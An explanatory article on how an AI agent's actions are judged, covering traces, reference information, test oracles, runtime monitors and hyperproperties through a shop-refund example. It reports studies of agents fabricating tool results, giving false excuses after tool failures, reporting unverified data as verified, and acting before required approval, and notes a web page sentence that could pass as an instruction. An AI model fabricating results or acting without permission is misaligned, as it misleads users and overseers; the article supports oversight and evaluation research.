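# What an AI agent's action is judged against: traces, reference information and the records monitoring needs

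## What does it mean to call an agent's action correct?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like look up an order, issue a refund, edit a file or send a message. An action is one step in which the agent queries or changes something outside itself. It is usually a tool call with its arguments, which are the values passed to the tool, such as an order number. Once an agent can move money or delete files, the people who run it need a way to judge whether a given action was correct.

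The state of the systems an agent acts on is their condition at a given moment, such as the rows in a database or the files in a folder. Software around the agent usually records the run. The narrowest record is the action log, which holds the tool calls, their arguments and the return codes that report success or failure. A full trace adds the messages, the tool outputs and the agent's written reasoning.

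Researchers define a trace differently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) uses "trajectory" for the sequence of reasoning, tool calls and observations. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training AI auditors to find rule violations by agents, also counts the state of the environment as part of the trace. It is clearer to separate the trace from the state of the environment, because a company can store every message of a run and still have no copy of the database as it was at the time.

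A judge is the person, program or model that gives the verdict on an action. A monitor is a system that watches an agent in use and flags or stops the actions it judges wrong.

Besides a record, a judge needs a specification, a statement of what should be done. Even an ordinary program is correct only relative to a specification. The lecture notes *Program Correctness* (2007) call a program correct if it meets its specification in all cases, so a single failing case makes it incorrect. The textbook chapter *Contracts and Assertions* says more generally that correctness is "always relative to something else". For example, a function that returns the larger of two numbers is correct if it is supposed to return the maximum, but the same code is incorrect if it is supposed to return the minimum.

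An agent's action is correct or incorrect relative to reference information, which is whatever a judge compares the action with. The judge also needs a comparison rule to settle, for example, whether a refund has to match the price to the cent, or whether two differently worded replies count as the same answer. The reference information and comparison rule that the judge treats as decisive make up the reference standard for that judgement. For agents, the rule is often harder to write down than the reference information because, as Huo and colleagues point out, the same request can have several acceptable responses, and which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking.

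### One log, four possible errors

Take a shop whose support agent handles cancellations. A customer writes in. The agent calls `cancel_order` on order 4417 and then refunds $120. Both calls return success codes, and the agent tells the customer "done". Nothing in the log looks wrong, and quite possibly nothing is. But exactly the same log fits each of these situations:

- The customer had named order 4471. The agent swapped two digits and cancelled a different order.
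- A human colleague had already refunded the order that morning. The refund tool does not check for earlier refunds, so the customer now has the money twice.
- The $120 came from an outdated record. A discount had brought the price down, and the customer had paid $102.
- The order contained several items. The customer wanted to be rid of one of them and thought the agent would cancel only that one.

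There are four kinds of reference information, and each of these errors shows up against a different one. A judge catches the swapped digits by comparing the call with the instructions, here the customer's message. The judge catches the double refund by checking the state before the action, which already contained a refund. Catching the overpayment requires an established fact, the amount the customer really paid. The cancelled extras count as an error only when compared with the user's own understanding of what "cancel it" would do.

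These categories overlap a little. The amount the customer paid is presumably also stored in a database, but it counts as an established fact because it holds whatever the systems contain. The state is the condition of the systems, including their mistakes. In the overpayment case, the outdated record is part of the state, and a judge who checked the refund against it would find that the two matched exactly.

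A longer record helps with only some of these errors. The full trace includes the customer's message, and therefore the number 4471, but it includes the earlier refund only if the agent checked for one. The customer's intention may not be recorded anywhere. The same log is consistent with a correct refund and four faulty ones, which is the core of a proof that a log can be insufficient.

A judge also needs to check the agent's claim that a task is "done". Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user, and check each message against what the agent had read and done. They argue that conventional logs record which tools an agent called and with which parameters, but not whether the user received an accurate account. In all four situations, "done" is true of the calls but misleading about the result.

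### The test oracle

Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever they use to judge whether a result is right. The term comes from a 1978 paper by Howden, a software-testing researcher, according to Howden's own 2008 account. Under a 1981 definition that the tester Michael Bolton quotes on the blog DevelopSense, testing requires "an external mechanism" for checking output. This mechanism can be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or an informal description of requirements.

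The word "external" matters because, as Howden warns in the 2008 paper, validating a program's behaviour by looking at the program's own state would be circular. The same mistake is possible with an agent. Suppose an agent writes "$120 refunded" into the order record, and a judge then confirms the refund by reading that record. This check shows only that two of the agent's outputs agree, not that the refund was made.

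Many oracles can show only that an output is wrong, or only that it is correct. Howden illustrates this with a program that merges two sorted files into one. The length of the output must equal the sum of the two input lengths. An output that fails this check is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. Howden calls this a necessity oracle. A sufficiency oracle can only confirm that an output is correct. When one of the input files is empty, the output must equal the other, so a match proves that the output is correct. The oracle returns "unknown" in every case this test does not cover. Return codes behave much like a necessity oracle for the shop's agent. An error code on the refund call is good evidence that the refund failed, but a success code does not rule out any of the four situations.

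Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs is about programs whose output nobody can practically check, often because people wrote the program to find the answer in the first place. Weyuker suggested comparing the program with a second, independently written one, which testers call a pseudo-oracle. Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of a cosine of 4.2, which is impossible for any angle. Much agent work seems non-testable in Weyuker's sense. If someone at the shop had already worked out what to refund, there would be little reason to have the agent do it.

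The standard map of the field is a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, which draws on 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Formally, they treat an oracle as a partial function $D$ from sequences of test activities (things done to a system and observations of how it responds) to true or false. "Partial" means that for some sequences $D$ gives no verdict. They then imagine a ground-truth oracle $G$ that always gives the right answer, and define two virtues by comparison with it:

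- $D$ is sound if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, so everything it accepts really is right.
- $D$ is complete if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, so it accepts everything that is right.

An unsound oracle accepts the double refund, and an incomplete one rejects a correct refund, for example because the agent made its calls in an unusual order. Outside trivial cases nobody has access to $G$, so agent benchmarks score agents or judges against a gold label instead, a verdict that is assumed to be true but can be mistaken.

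Barr and colleagues sort the literature into four groups: specified oracles (317 publications), derived oracles (245), implicit oracles (76), and work on cases where no automatic oracle exists and a human has to decide (56). All four have counterparts for agents.

A *specified* oracle checks behaviour against a formal statement of what should happen. For the shop, that statement might be a rule that no refund exceeds the amount paid. Mishra and colleagues built a fuller version for a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. For 16 of them, a short program decides from the tool arguments, tool outputs, replies and database whether the agent broke the rule. The other four needed more interpretation, such as deciding whether the customer had explicitly confirmed. During training the researchers used a language model to help judge these four, though they later wrote deterministic checks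 for them too. The usual problem with specified oracles is that the specification is too abstract to compare with concrete output, or that nobody has written one (shops tend to write their refund policies in prose).

*Derived* oracles take their expectations from an existing source, such as an older version of the system, its documentation or its past runs. The benchmark τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines, probably belongs here. According to *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark executes a reference sequence of tool calls, compares the resulting database with the one the agent left, and also requires certain strings to appear in what the agent said. This method is close to Weyuker's second program. Another example, from the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), is AgentAuditor, which builds its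 oracle from earlier, labelled interactions.

There is also an easier derived check, which testers call a metamorphic relation. This is a relation that must hold between several runs of the same system. If a customer asks for the same cancellation in different words, the refund should be the same. If it differs, at least one run is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which.

An *implicit* oracle needs no knowledge of the task. Crashes and unhandled errors are nearly always faults, so a tester can look for them in almost any program. For an agent, the equivalents would be a tool error or an endless loop of repeated calls. This kind of oracle takes the least effort to set up, but it seems to be weak for agents because, as Huo and colleagues observe, an agent can fail silently where a traditional program would throw an exception. An implicit oracle catches none of the four errors on order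 4417.

That leaves the *human* oracle, for example a support manager who reads the conversation and decides. Barr and colleagues focus mainly on reducing the human's effort, through fewer, shorter or more readable test cases. Agent traces are long and full of natural language, so developers increasingly give the manager's job to a language model. The model still needs something to compare the action with. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* also stresses that the trace under review must correspond to the run that actually took place.

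### Executed, successful, permitted

Calling an agent's action correct can mean that it executed, that it reached the goal, or that it was permitted.

Whether an action executed is the narrowest of the three questions. An action executes when the tool carries it out and the state changes accordingly. The action on order 4417 executed in every version of the example. A success code is direct evidence only about execution.

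The goal is reached when the resulting state is the one the user wanted. An agent can execute a call flawlessly and still miss the goal, for example by cancelling order 4417 when the customer named 4471. The goal can also be reached when the agent's call fails. If the warehouse had already cancelled the right order, the call might return an error even though the customer has the cancellation they wanted.

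An action is permitted if it follows the rules on who may ask for it, which checks must come first and what limits apply. Mishra and colleagues give an example in which the answers to the first two questions are yes, but the action is not permitted. A user asks for the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo next Friday. The agent finds a valid itinerary, summarises it and books it straight away. The user has the flight, but the policy required the user to explicitly approve the itinerary and price before any booking.

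The user's consent does not make an action permitted either. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies requests that look fine to the user and the model but break an organisation's policy because of facts missing from the agent's context. Human reviewers found that each of the five models tested committed violations in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases.

Scores for success and permission need to stay linked run by run. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of web agents, writes $C_i = 1$ if the agent completes task $i$ and $P_i = 1$ if it complies with policy, and then reports completion under policy over $N$ tasks:

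$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \times P_i$$

CuP cannot be calculated from the average completion and compliance rates alone. An agent with 80% completion and 80% compliance could have a CuP anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much its failures overlap. Compliance alone can also make an agent look better than it is, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 trials on tasks with explicit prohibitions. Most failures on those tasks occurred because the agents left required work undone.

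Published estimates of how often successful runs contain violations vary widely. Cao and colleagues found violations in 27–78% of successful runs on τ-bench for three models from 2025. They defined violations broadly, including misstating a policy to the customer or leaving a question unanswered, and used a language model as the judge. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which tested for breaches of encoded rules, found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it found violations in 1 of 152 successful runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another.

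Part of the spread comes from what the success check already covers. On the airline tasks, a run succeeds when the final database matches the expected one. A forbidden change to the database will often prevent a match, so the run fails the check. But a booking made one message too early, before the customer says yes, leaves the same database as one made afterward, so the check misses it.

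## Can the trace alone show whether an action was correct?

A trace alone can show whether some actions were correct, but not all. A judge who has only the action log for order 4417 will give the same verdict whether the refund was right or wrong, so the judge will be mistaken in one of the two cases. A more capable judge would do no better, because the log is the same in both cases.

How often such a judge has to be wrong depends on how common each situation is. Let $t$ be the trace, and let $q$ be the probability that the action is correct given that trace:

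$$q = P(\text{correct} \mid t)$$

If the judge accepts the action, the verdict is wrong with probability $1-q$. If the judge rejects it, the verdict is wrong with probability $q$. The best the judge can do is pick the less risky verdict, so the least possible probability of error is

$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

Choosing at random does not help. A judge who accepts with probability $a$ is wrong with probability $a(1-q) + (1-a)q$. This is a weighted average of the two risks, so it cannot be lower than the smaller one.

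Suppose a shop has 100 cancellation logs that are identical in every respect that matters, and 20 of the cancellations were wrong. Then $q = 0.8$ and the least possible error is 0.2. The best policy is to accept all 100, which makes 20 mistakes. Rejecting all 100 makes 80 mistakes, and accepting a random 80 makes 32 on average (16 wrong cancellations accepted and 16 right ones rejected). A judge that accepts everything is right 80% of the time but catches no errors, which is a reason to be careful with accuracy figures for judges.

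Suppose the judge also sees the customers' messages, and that in 12 of the 20 wrong cases the agent cancelled a different order from the one the customer named. The judge can correctly reject those 12 because the order numbers differ. In the other 88 cases the numbers match and 80 of the cancellations are right, so the best verdict is still to accept them all, which produces 8 mistakes. The messages therefore lower the minimum error rate from 20% to 8%. The remaining 8 are errors like the double refund, which a comparison with the message cannot catch.

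Extra information cannot raise this minimum, since a judge can ignore it, but it lowers the minimum only if it changes some verdict. Suppose the shop adds the time of day to the logs, and 15 of the 50 daytime cancellations were wrong, compared with 5 of the 50 at night. Accepting is still the best verdict for both groups, so the judge still makes 20 mistakes. But the times would help a manager who can check only 50 cases by hand, because 15 of the 20 wrong cancellations happened during the day.

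The formula also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If missing a wrong cancellation is five times as bad as needlessly flagging a right one, accepting a log has an expected harm of $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, and flagging it has an expected harm of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. Flagging all 100 logs then minimizes expected harm, although it produces more mistakes.

Full traces are rarely identical word for word, so in practice $q$ is the share of correct actions among runs that a judge could not tell apart by anything relevant. Because $q$ is usually unknown, the argument shows that a limit exists but not how tight it is. For some actions, the trace is enough to determine whether the action was correct, so $q$ is 0 or 1 and the limit disappears.

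### What a single run cannot show

Computer scientists who study runtime verification, which means checking a program's behaviour while it runs, found another limit that remains even when the record of a run is complete.

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching one execution of a program and stopping it when the next step would break a rule. The monitor knows the steps so far, but not the future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

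- Each execution keeps or breaks the rule on its own, whatever happens in other executions.
- Once an execution has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which means they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is that a program must not send anything after it has read a file. The same rule makes sense for an agent that handles confidential files, and the monitor has to record only whether the agent has opened one. Mishra and colleagues tested a rule with much the same form, that an agent must not book a flight before the user approves.

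The second condition excludes some rules that sound reasonable. For example, a monitor that stops any run in which a customer is left without a flight would stop an agent that cancels the old flight before buying the new one, even though the run would have ended well. A judge who reads the finished trace would not make this mistake, because the trace includes the new booking. The third condition excludes "every customer eventually gets a reply", because a reply could always still come. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes the rule enforceable.

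One requirement in Basin and colleagues' (2012) refinement of Schneider's result is that inspecting the sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether it complies. Whether it is enough depends on what the sequence includes. "No order gets two refunds" is a safety property of the shop's whole refund history. A monitor that sees only the agent's own calls cannot enforce it, because it would miss a first refund made by a human colleague.

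For other rules, even the complete history of one run is not enough to tell whether a system complies. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a rule a trace property if it sorts individual runs into allowed and forbidden ones. A hyperproperty sorts whole systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. Their main examples concern secrets. One program might arbitrarily choose to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program leaks the secret bit by always outputting it. Either program can output 1, so a run that outputs 1 does not show whether the program leaks the secret.

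Suppose a shop's agent can see an internal fraud score but must not let the score affect how it treats customers. The agent refuses a refund. To find out whether the score influenced the refusal, a judge has to know what the agent would have done with the same request and a different score. The agent's written reasoning might mention the score, but if it does not, the score may still have played a part. One way to write such a rule, which Clarkson and Schneider take from earlier work, is

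$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad t[0] =_L t'[0] \ \Rightarrow\ t \approx_L t'$$

Here $T$ is the set of possible runs, $t[0]$ is the state in which run $t$ starts, and $L$ stands for an observer who isn't allowed to see the secret, in this case the customer. If two runs start in states that look the same to the customer, they must look the same throughout. A single run can't show that an agent breaks this rule, but two runs can. Showing that an agent keeps it would require knowing about all possible runs.

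Rules about averages are also hyperproperties. Under the rule "the mean response time over all runs is under one second", whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), a recent survey, also includes robustness among hyperproperties. The metamorphic check with a reworded cancellation request is a rule of this kind.

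A monitor of single runs can still give some protection by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, it can bar the agent from deciding refunds after opening a fraud score, so the score cannot influence those decisions. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks work this way. However, they also block runs in which the agent would have behaved properly.

### Errors that are visible in a trace

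Many errors can be found without outside information. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators marked the errors in 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or repaired software. They found 841, between five and six per trace. About 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. In other cases the agent repeated a call needlessly, misread a tool's output or invented a result. The annotators did not check anything outside the traces, so the count includes only errors that a careful reader can find from the trace alone, and there is no indication of how many others there were.

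A trace also records the order of events, which can show that an agent acted too early. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a case where the rules may permit a refund and the result may be correct, yet the agent never established the evidence it needed before acting. A program can find such cases by replaying the trace and checking whether the required lookups came first. If they didn't, the agent's decision was unsupported, even if the refund was correct by luck.

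The trace often makes it easy to prove that an agent invented a tool result. If the answer contains a temperature "from the weather service" and the trace contains no call to that service, the agent made the number up. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. The cause was largely the software around the agent, which allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, then ended the run without executing the call.

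A harder case is a call that goes through but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as an account balance, that a model could get only from a tool, and made every tool call fail. The model sometimes stated a value anyway or gave a false excuse instead of reporting the failure. For example, it claimed that it could not access account balances when it had a tool for that purpose. These two outcomes made up 10% to 25% of responses, depending on the system prompt.

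The rate depended most on whether the tool signalled its failure. With a typical deployment prompt, it was 0% when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out. The main experiments used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, but three other models showed a similar pattern.

The narrow action log is of little use here because the return code was "ok". The full trace is much more useful. If the tool output contains `#Zx!!` where the balance should be and the agent reports a balance of $4,182.30, a judge can see that the number did not come from the tool. Developers can also make such traces easier to judge. Sethi and colleagues instructed the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering, which cut the rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the model wrote FAILED, it then reported honestly more than 99% of the time.

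The trace of a longer run often contains evidence against the agent's beliefs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A judge could see the mistake from the trace alone.

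To find out how typical this is, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run they identified the original fault, the point at which the failure became visible, and any evidence before that point that contradicted the error. The trace contained such evidence in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. In another kind of fault, an agent passed a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, which then reported success.

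The original fault typically came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, so a judge who used this evidence could have stepped in long before the end. But the study covers only failed runs. Successful runs may contain contradictions too, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how many false alarms such a judge would raise. A language model did the annotation. In 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, the original fault it chose was within one step of the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive. In nearly all of the runs, the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system, so an error like the double refund could hardly have occurred in them.

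### Scoring a run without a reference

Several research groups have built judges that need no correct answer or model solution to compare a run with. The usual reason is that a task can have many valid solutions and writing them all down is too expensive. A good example is TRACE, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, designed for agents that alternate between written thoughts and tool calls. TRACE collects each call into an "evidence bank". After step $t$, the bank is

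$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{e_1, \dots, e_t\}, \qquad e_k = (a_k, i_k, o_k)$$

where $a_k$ is the tool the agent used at step $k$, $i_k$ is the input and $o_k$ is the output. A language model then scores the run on three measures:

- **Efficiency** is the share of the evidence that the final answer needed, $|\mathcal{E}_{\min}| / |\mathcal{E}_n|$, where $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest sufficient subset and $\mathcal{E}_n$ is the full bank. An agent that makes ten calls and needs four of them scores 0.4.
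- **Hallucination** is the share of steps in which the agent's thought does not follow from the evidence collected before that step.
- **Adaptivity** is whether the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

Kim and colleagues tested TRACE by planting flaws in correct solutions from an existing benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE classified steps correctly 94.6% of the time for efficiency, 95.2% for hallucination and 99.6% for adaptivity. Without the evidence bank, the same model scored 86.1%, 89.7% and 98.8%. In a 2026 conference presentation, Kim and colleagues also compared TRACE with an earlier method on tasks with several valid solutions. TRACE scored 98.7, and the earlier method scored 77.3.

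These are good results for what TRACE measures, which is whether the trace supports a thought, not whether the thought is true. Kim and colleagues deliberately count a thought as a hallucination if the agent relied on its own knowledge, even if that knowledge was right. Conversely, a thought that follows from a false tool output passes. If the shop's agent looks up order 4417 and finds the outdated price of $120, its decision to refund $120 is fully grounded in the trace.

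Other groups have tried to find the errors that the TRAIL annotators marked. In May 2025, the best model that Deshpande and colleagues tested scored only 11% on naming both the place and the type of an error. Later methods do far better by splitting up the work. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used separate specialised judges to check things such as the quality of the plan, the tool calls and the consistency of the reasoning. On 59 test traces, these judges found 267 of 281 errors (95%) and located 241 of them (86%). A single general judge found 154 and located 138. These figures do not include false alarms.

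In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks judged each step of the trace separately and added some checks on the whole run. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 62% of the errors this method reported on the research tasks matched an annotated error in both place and type, as did 64% on the software tasks. When the same model read each trace in one go, the figures were 15% and 1%. The information was already in the traces, but the earlier method extracted it poorly. They also found inconsistencies in the annotations. When an agent made the same malformed call several times in one run, the annotators sometimes marked the model's output as the error and sometimes the tool call.

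The annotators and judges in these tests worked only from the traces, so even a perfect score on TRAIL would not mean that a judge can catch a double refund.

### How well does a trace predict failure?

Finding flaws in a trace is a different task from telling whether the run failed. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests automated auditors on both tasks, with different amounts of the record available in three "information states". Before a run (PRE), an auditor sees only how the developer has set up the agent, including the tools it may use, and can check whether the agent has more permissions than it needs. During the run (LIVE), the auditor sees the steps so far and can try to predict failure. After the run (POST), the auditor sees the finished trace and can try to determine whether and where the run failed.

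CatchBench scores failure prediction and detection with ROC-AUC, the probability that an auditor rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. The table shows the range across auditors. The LIVE scores are averages over four points in the run, including the end.

| Runs | LIVE | POST |
|---|---|---|
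| SWE-Gym (376 software tasks) | 0.534–0.818 | 0.319–0.850 |
| τ-bench (660 customer-service tasks) | 0.541–0.645 | 0.490–0.665 |

On τ-bench, no auditor reached the researchers' early-warning threshold of 0.70 at any point in the run. Even with the finished trace, the best auditor was not far above chance.

The SWE-Gym scores are much higher, but run length explains much of this. Failed runs tend to be shorter, and a model given only the size of the run scored 0.794 a quarter of the way through. A real monitor could not do the same, because nobody can tell when a quarter of a run has passed until the run ends. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether information about how the steps depend on one another helps. It did not improve the score over a flexible model of run size (−0.005), although it had seemed to add 0.147 over a cruder one.

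The τ-bench result is what we would expect from the indistinguishability argument, since the auditors did not have the reference database that largely determines success on that benchmark. But the result does not prove that the traces lacked the necessary information because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a weak method can produce the same low score as a thin record. The auditors worked mainly from structural features, such as the number of steps and the links between them, and a judge who understood the conversation might do better.

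In a separate task, CatchBench had language models read a failed trace and name the step with the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of 126 runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they did not always have the whole trace. But they were told that each run had failed, whereas a deployed monitor would first have to detect the failure.

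### Does a full enough trace contain its own reference?

One could object that most of these problems come from incomplete traces. A full trace contains the customer's message, the policy in the agent's instructions and the records the agent looked up. On this view, a judge can assess the action by comparing it with the rest of the trace.

Gurram's study is good evidence for the objection. The agents worked with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. From each user's request, Gurram's validator derives which calls the task required, with which arguments, and which values the answer had to contain. It then compares this specification with the trace, without using a human or language model as a judge. The validator's verdict differed from that of the majority of three human annotators in 18 of 85 cases. When Gurram checked these cases against the tools' true outputs, the outputs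 supported the validator's verdict in 16 and did not clearly support either verdict in the other 2.

The validator also catches errors that a check of the call's format would miss. Just before an agent made its first tool call, Gurram replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right kind, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of final answers that the validator marked wrong rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The share marked wrong by a panel of three language-model judges, which had only vague task descriptions to compare the answers with, rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

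So a recorded request can serve as a reference, but Gurram's setup guaranteed conditions that a real shop can't count on. The tools were simulators, so Gurram could recompute the right output for most tasks, and a replay reproduced all 10,396 logged outputs he checked. Nobody disputed the user's right to make the request. Gurram also left out tasks whose requirements the request did not settle, including 25 with relative dates. A word like "tomorrow" has no fixed meaning unless the record also includes the day the user wrote it.

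The objection also holds if "trace" is defined to include a copy of the database, the true price and the customer's intentions. But this only moves the reference information into the trace. Somebody still has to collect it, and the judge still has to know which parts of the trace to trust. A message or tool output in the trace can serve as a reference only if it is true, complete and authoritative.

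A recorded tool output can be false. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) gives the example of a calculator that returns 29 when the correct value is 30. The agent uses 30 anyway, without making another call. Judged against the trace, the agent ignored its tool and made up a number, although 30 is correct. If it had used 29, its reasoning would have looked well supported. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, similarly distinguishes between an answer that the trace supports and one that is correct.

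*AgentLTL* also shows that a judge can use outside information that nobody supplied. In one test, language models judged answers about software repositories without seeing any trace. The two larger models tested had precision between 76.6% and 87.5%, because they remembered many of these well-known libraries from training. Such a judge is using its memory as a reference, even if it seems to need none, and that memory does not include private records such as what a customer paid for a particular order.

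A record can also be accurate but omit information needed to judge the action. Sethi and colleagues found this problem with their own judge. In 336 of their 1,024 requests, the user asked for something the tool was not built to provide, so an agent that answered "I can't access that" was telling the truth. Without a description of what the tool can do, a judge tends to label this answer a false excuse. A human annotator checked ten cases where the judge had done so, and the judge was wrong in all ten. A tool description is easy to leave out of a trace because it is not an event in the run. In the shop example, the missing information is the colleague's earlier refund.

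Questions of authority arise mostly with messages. A customer may write that a manager has already promised a full refund. The trace then contains an accurate copy of the message, but the customer's claim does not authorise the refund. Or the agent may open a web page that contains the sentence "refund the full amount". This sentence appears in the trace like any other text, and a judge who treats it as an instruction will wrongly conclude that the agent was told to give the refund. Before comparing an action with a message in the trace, a judge needs to know who wrote the message and whether that person was entitled to decide the matter.

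## How do instructions serve as a reference, and what if they are incomplete?

Instructions are usually the easiest reference information to get, since a full trace already contains most of them. To check an agent's actions against them, a judge has to collect the instructions in force when the agent acted, split them into requirements and prohibitions, match each one to the agent's actions, and look at what remains unmatched.

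Suppose the shop's policy tells the agent to check a customer's identity before changing an order, and never to refund more than the customer paid. A customer asks the agent to cancel order 4471, refund the money and email a receipt. A minute later the customer adds that the receipt isn't necessary. The judge's list looks like this:

| Instruction | From | Kind | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
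| Check identity before changing an order | Shop | Requirement | An identity check earlier than the cancellation |
| Refund no more than the customer paid | Shop | Prohibition | No refund above that amount |
| Cancel order 4471 | Customer | Requirement | A successful cancellation of 4471 |
| Refund the money | Customer | Requirement | A refund for 4471 |
| Email a receipt | Customer | Withdrawn | Nothing |

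The agent checks the customer's identity, cancels and refunds order 4417, and signs the customer up for the newsletter. Two requirements have no matching action, because the agent did not cancel or refund order 4471. Three actions have no matching instruction. Swapping two digits in the order number accounts for both missing actions and two of the unmatched ones, so the number of unmatched items is a poor measure of how many mistakes the agent made.

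An action can be correct without a matching instruction. The agent probably had to look up the order before cancelling it, although nobody told it to. Lookups rarely do harm, so it makes sense to require an instruction only for actions that change something or send a message. The newsletter fails this test because nobody asked for it, even though no rule prohibits it.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores requirements and prohibitions separately, and counts a run as a success only if it passes both checks. In one task, the agent has to set the access permissions of a directory. It must complete certain configuration and validation steps as well as produce the right output file. An agent that reads a forbidden source of credentials fails even if the final permissions are correct.

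Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, automate part of the matching for runs that have failed. A language model writes constraints based on the tool descriptions, the policy (if there is one) and the run so far. Each constraint $C$ has a guard $g_C$, which determines whether the constraint applies at step $k$, and an assertion $\phi_C$, which comes out as satisfied or violated:

$$\text{Eval}_C(k) = \begin{cases} \text{skip} & \text{if } g_C(k) = 0 \\ \phi_C(k) & \text{if } g_C(k) = 1 \end{cases}$$

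For the identity rule, the guard could be "this step calls `cancel_order`" and the assertion could be "an earlier step confirmed the customer's identity". A judge model then reads the trace and the list of violations, and names the first failure the run did not recover from. On 39 failed τ-bench runs, giving GPT-5 the list raised its accuracy at naming the step where this failure occurred from 29.9% to 42.7%.

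### Why missing actions are harder to judge

A guard works well for wrong actions because it can be attached to a step. A skipped refund has no step, so the constraint has to be attached to something else, such as the end of the conversation, and it exists only if somebody listed the refund as a requirement. This gap is serious because omissions can be common, as they were in *CRM-Agent-Bench*.

Even when the judge knows that a refund is missing, there are several possible explanations:

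- The agent forgot it, which is a failure.
- The shop's policy ruled it out, and the agent was right to refuse.
- The customer had a change of mind and kept the order.
- The agent asked the customer a question and is still waiting for the answer.

The action log can be the same in all four cases. The full trace will often show which case applies, but not if the customer withdrew the request by phone or the trace leaves out the policy.

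Barke and colleagues provide a way to separate some of these explanations. They annotated 170 failed runs by hand and used yes/no questions to sort the decisive failures into nine categories. A failure counts as a failure to follow instructions only if the agent had the right goal and all the information it needed, but still skipped, reordered or added a step. If specific information was missing and the agent went ahead anyway or did not ask for it, the category is "under-specified user intent". The table shows the categories most relevant to instructions, as percentages of the failed runs from each source.

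| Decisive failure | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | Earlier collections (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions or plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Under-specified user intent | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No tool for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Blocked by a safety policy or website | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |

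Flash diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and Magentic-One is a general system for web and file tasks. The columns differ greatly, so the τ-bench figures are probably a poor guide to other kinds of agent. The study covers only failures, so it has no category for a withdrawn request.

People can apply these categories consistently. When three annotators independently labelled 30 runs, their mean Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge model, GPT-5, did much worse on under-specified intent, the largest category on τ-bench with 13 of the 39 failures. It labelled none of them correctly in three attempts, with or without the list of violations. One likely reason the list did not help is that a detail the user never gave leads to no written constraint that could be violated.

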